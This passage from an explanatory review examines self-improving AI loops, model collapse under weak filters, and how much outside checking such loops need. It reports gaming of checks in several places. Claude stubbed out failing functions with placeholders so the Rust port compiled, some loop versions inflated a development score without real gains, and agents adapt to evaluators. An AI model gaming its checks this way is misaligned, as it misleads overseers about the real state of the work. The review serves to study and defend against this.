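Without the filter, the Python runs degraded even with correct marking. The model began to write programs whose output depended on, for example, a random internal ordering, so the right answer could differ between executions of the same program. Programs in the artificial language always give the same output, and there correct marking kept accuracy near its starting level. Marking by agreement without the filter lowered accuracy in both languages. In Python, after about 200 steps, the solver's answers agreed with each other almost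 perfectly, but nearly all of them were wrong.

In this study, the loop still learned without an answer key for the reward, as long as the filter worked. Chen and colleagues summarise the study as showing that collapse is the default when either the filter or the reward fails, but the two failures did not have equal effects.

Earlier results give a reason not to rely on the filter alone. The maths problems used by He and colleagues needed no such filter, yet even their most stable training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Pu and colleagues' runs lasted at most 700 steps. A filter may therefore delay collapse in some loops without preventing it.

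With the filter off and a reward for agreement, the loop counterintuitively collapsed faster when the interpreter's real outputs helped to score the problem-setter than when the problem-setter relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues think the real outputs led the problem-setter to write cleaner programs, on which the solver could reach agreement sooner. That is hard to reconcile with their other explanation, that agreement comes most easily on ambiguous programs. Both loops ended near zero, so only the speed of the collapse is surprising.

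The experiments also varied how strict the filter was. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how much checking a loop needs. Valid programs always passed the filter, and faulty ones passed with a probability that ranged from 0 to 100%. The solver was rewarded for agreement throughout.

At a leak of 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training problems jumped from 16 to 44 points, but accuracy on separate test problems barely changed, at 67%. Test accuracy was still 65% at a leak of 20%, then fell to 0.4% at a leak of 40%. This collapse didn't show in the average on a broader set of tests, which was 33%, slightly above where it had started.

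A filter that stops 60% of faulty programs and no good ones is much better than chance. Pu and colleagues cite a proof that, on a fixed set of problems, training with an unreliable checker makes the model worse only if the checker is worse than chance. Their loop failed even though its checker was still much better than chance. They attribute this to feedback, since faulty programs that enter the training set influence the next programs the model writes. A checker that is good enough for training on a fixed set of problems may therefore not be good enough for a loop.

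Even a perfect filter didn't keep the loop improving indefinitely. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed problems were usable, and progress stalled once the model had worked through the ones it had stored. Loosening the filter didn't help. When Pu and colleagues trained with a strict filter for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak, accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% when the filter stayed strict. But a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm, so some of this difference may be chance variation between runs.

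### Three loops with strong checks

Some systems that combine language models with strong outside checks have produced valuable work. In each, the check covered a precisely defined part of the job, and people or other models judged the rest.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system, improves programs by something like natural selection. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the search builds on the promising ones. According to Chen and colleagues, it has found faster code for multiplying matrices, better scheduling for data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips, and Google has used these discoveries in its own AI infrastructure.

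The evaluator can check whether a new program scores higher than the old one, but not whether the score measures the right thing, so people have to choose the problem and decide what to count. For example, a schedule that does well on recorded workloads may do badly if next year's workloads are different. Success also depends on the search as well as the evaluator. Chen and colleagues cite controlled studies of similar systems in which results depended heavily on how the search divided its budget between many shallow attempts and a few deeper ones.

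Mathematics allows a stricter check. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is that waves that can focus very sharply for a moment are far less focused at a typical moment. Yang Liang (2026), writing in Chinese for the news site DoNews, reports that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October, had a version in the proof-checking language Lean the next day, and has published both.

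Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about another proof announced that month. If someone formalised a weaker statement by mistake, Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Lean also doesn't assess whether a result is important or whether anyone can learn from the proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher who had read an earlier OpenAI proof complained that the Lean version gave no understanding of why the result was true.

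The dates suggest that Lean checked a finished proof and didn't guide the search for it round by round. If so, the models found the argument with little or no formal checking, and Lean mainly added certainty about the result. That certainty is useful because proofs that haven't been formalized may be wrong. OpenAI released many other results the same month, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

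The third example is an ordinary engineering project. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. Typically, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the fixes.

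The outside checks were the Rust compiler, which at one stage reported about 16,000 errors, and Bun's existing tests. People had strong reason to trust the tests, which predated the translation and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Over two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23, and the final version passed on all six platforms. On Linux alone, the tests made more than 1.3 million individual checks. Sumner confirmed that Claude hadn't skipped or deleted any tests.

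Sumner and the Claude reviewers had to judge everything else, including whether the new code behaved like the old in situations no test covered. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and they caught several serious memory errors in code that had compiled cleanly. So the closed part of the loop was useful too, although nobody measured how many errors it missed.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions. One came from a line of code that looked almost the same in Zig and Rust, which added a file to a list inside a safety check. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive. As a result, the file was never added to the list, and part of the tool for updating web pages during development stopped working.

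### What a passing result leaves open

Bun's regressions show that even a very large set of tests can miss faults. After the merge, the team added a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to the software. It ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 further fixes. Each new kind of check can find faults that earlier checks weren't designed to detect.

A loop can also satisfy a check without achieving the goal behind it. When Sumner asked Claude to get the Rust code to compile, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with placeholders that did nothing, and the code compiled. Sumner caught this by reading the output and changed the reviewers' instructions. The tests would probably have caught many of the placeholders later, but a loop whose only check was the compiler would have accepted them.

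Suppose a system can propose any program as its next version, including programs that adapt to the evaluator, and a gate must accept or reject each one in finite time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no gate can then both accept every improvement and reject every other change. With time limits and a finite list of candidates, exhaustive checking works, but only for the score that the gate can compute within those limits. That score can rise with every accepted change while the system's true performance falls.

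A practical defence is to keep some checks outside the loop. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* lets agents keep writing their own tests but adds a small sealed audit before any new version goes into use. The audit compares the new version with the current one on cases the agent doesn't control, and allows only a small drop in score. An agent can't tailor its work to cases it never sees, although repeated audits could gradually reveal what those cases contain.

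A loop may detect that its own score has become misleading if it has something better to compare it with. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. New versions began to set records on the system's development score without doing any better on an external target. The system then started counting a very high development score against a version. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard.

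Even a perfect check of whether a loop has met its goal doesn't show that the goal is still worth pursuing. Suppose a loop spends months speeding up a feature that the company has since decided to drop. The speed measurements are accurate, every test passes and each version is faster than the last, but the work has no value. Chen and colleagues call this frame lock-in. It is hard to detect from inside the loop because the usual warning signs, such as falling variety or unjustified confidence, may not appear.

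The evidence is scattered, and much of it is indirect. In one cited study, saved records of earlier failures helped agents progress faster on open-ended tasks but could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the earlier approach. In simulated physics experiments, agents reached the right answer while defending an explanation that their own data contradicted.

Better judges of research proposals would solve only part of this problem. They could assess a direction already suggested, but someone would still have to think of alternatives and notice when the current direction had stopped mattering. Chen and colleagues propose a benchmark that would give systems outdated or badly specified goals and score them on whether they notice. The benchmark could measure how much evidence a system needs before it abandons a goal, and whether the system ever drops a line of work whose score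 is still rising. For now, people have to catch such goals, and they can do so only if they review the goals as well as the results.

### How often a loop needs a check

No one knows how much outside checking a loop of agents needs per round to keep improving, or at least to avoid getting worse. Chen and colleagues put this "exchange rate of grounding" first on their list of open problems. Turgeman and Tirer's result on mixing real and model-written data gives a rate of this kind, but only for a simple statistical model.

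How often a loop needs outside checking probably depends on how quickly it drifts and how much error the designer will tolerate. Suppose a draft starts out right, each unchecked round has a 5% chance of spoiling it, and the loop never repairs it without help. The draft is still right 90% of the time after two rounds, but 60% of the time after ten. A designer who wants it to be right at least 90% of the time must check it every two rounds and restore the last good version if it has gone wrong. If each round has a 1% chance of spoiling the draft, a check every ten rounds is enough.

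*The Verification Tax* (2026) derives a rule of this sort for the related problem of auditing whether a model's stated confidence still matches its accuracy as conditions change. The amount of fresh data needed each month is proportional to the speed of the drift and inversely proportional to the fourth power of the tolerated error. Under the paper's assumptions, a medical system would need about 3,100 new labelled cases a month, and halving the tolerated error would multiply that by 16. Loops that revise drafts may follow a different rule, but they too could well need much more checking as the tolerated error shrinks.

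The amount of checking matters in practice because checking a change can take far more computation than proposing it. In one run described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a self-improving system used about 15,000 tokens to devise an improvement and about 45 million to evaluate it. *Local-First RSI* (2026) reports a smaller loop in which ten rounds took 10 model calls to propose changes and 660 to test them. That loop stopped improving within three accepted changes, apparently because editing the prompt couldn't fix the remaining faults, so more checking wouldn't have helped.

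The effect of checking also depends on where the checks are placed. In *Vestrum* (2026), a reviewer that re-examined every finished answer on one memory test rewrote 82 of 120, repairing 5 and breaking 9. A different check on the same test compared each of the agent's notes with its source when the agent wrote it, and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined during development. A model did both checks, but the second had specific evidence to compare against.

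An experiment to measure the missing number would run the same loop many times and vary how often an outside check occurs, from every round to every second, fifth or tenth round, and never. It would also need to vary several other things separately:

- the share of the work that each check covers
- how often the check wrongly accepts bad work, and how often it wrongly rejects good work
- whether the loop learns only that a draft failed, or also where and why
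- whether the checks come early, late or at regular intervals
- the strength of the model and the type of task

Every version should have the same total resources, including those used for checks, because a loop with fewer checks could otherwise use the difference to produce more drafts. Some runs should receive random verdicts or irrelevant text in place of a real check, to separate the effect of the information from the effect of disturbing the loop. Researchers would then measure accuracy, coverage and confidence on questions that the loop never sees, over at least as many rounds as the loop would run in practice. They would look for the lowest rate of checking at which none of these measures gets worse, for each task and model.
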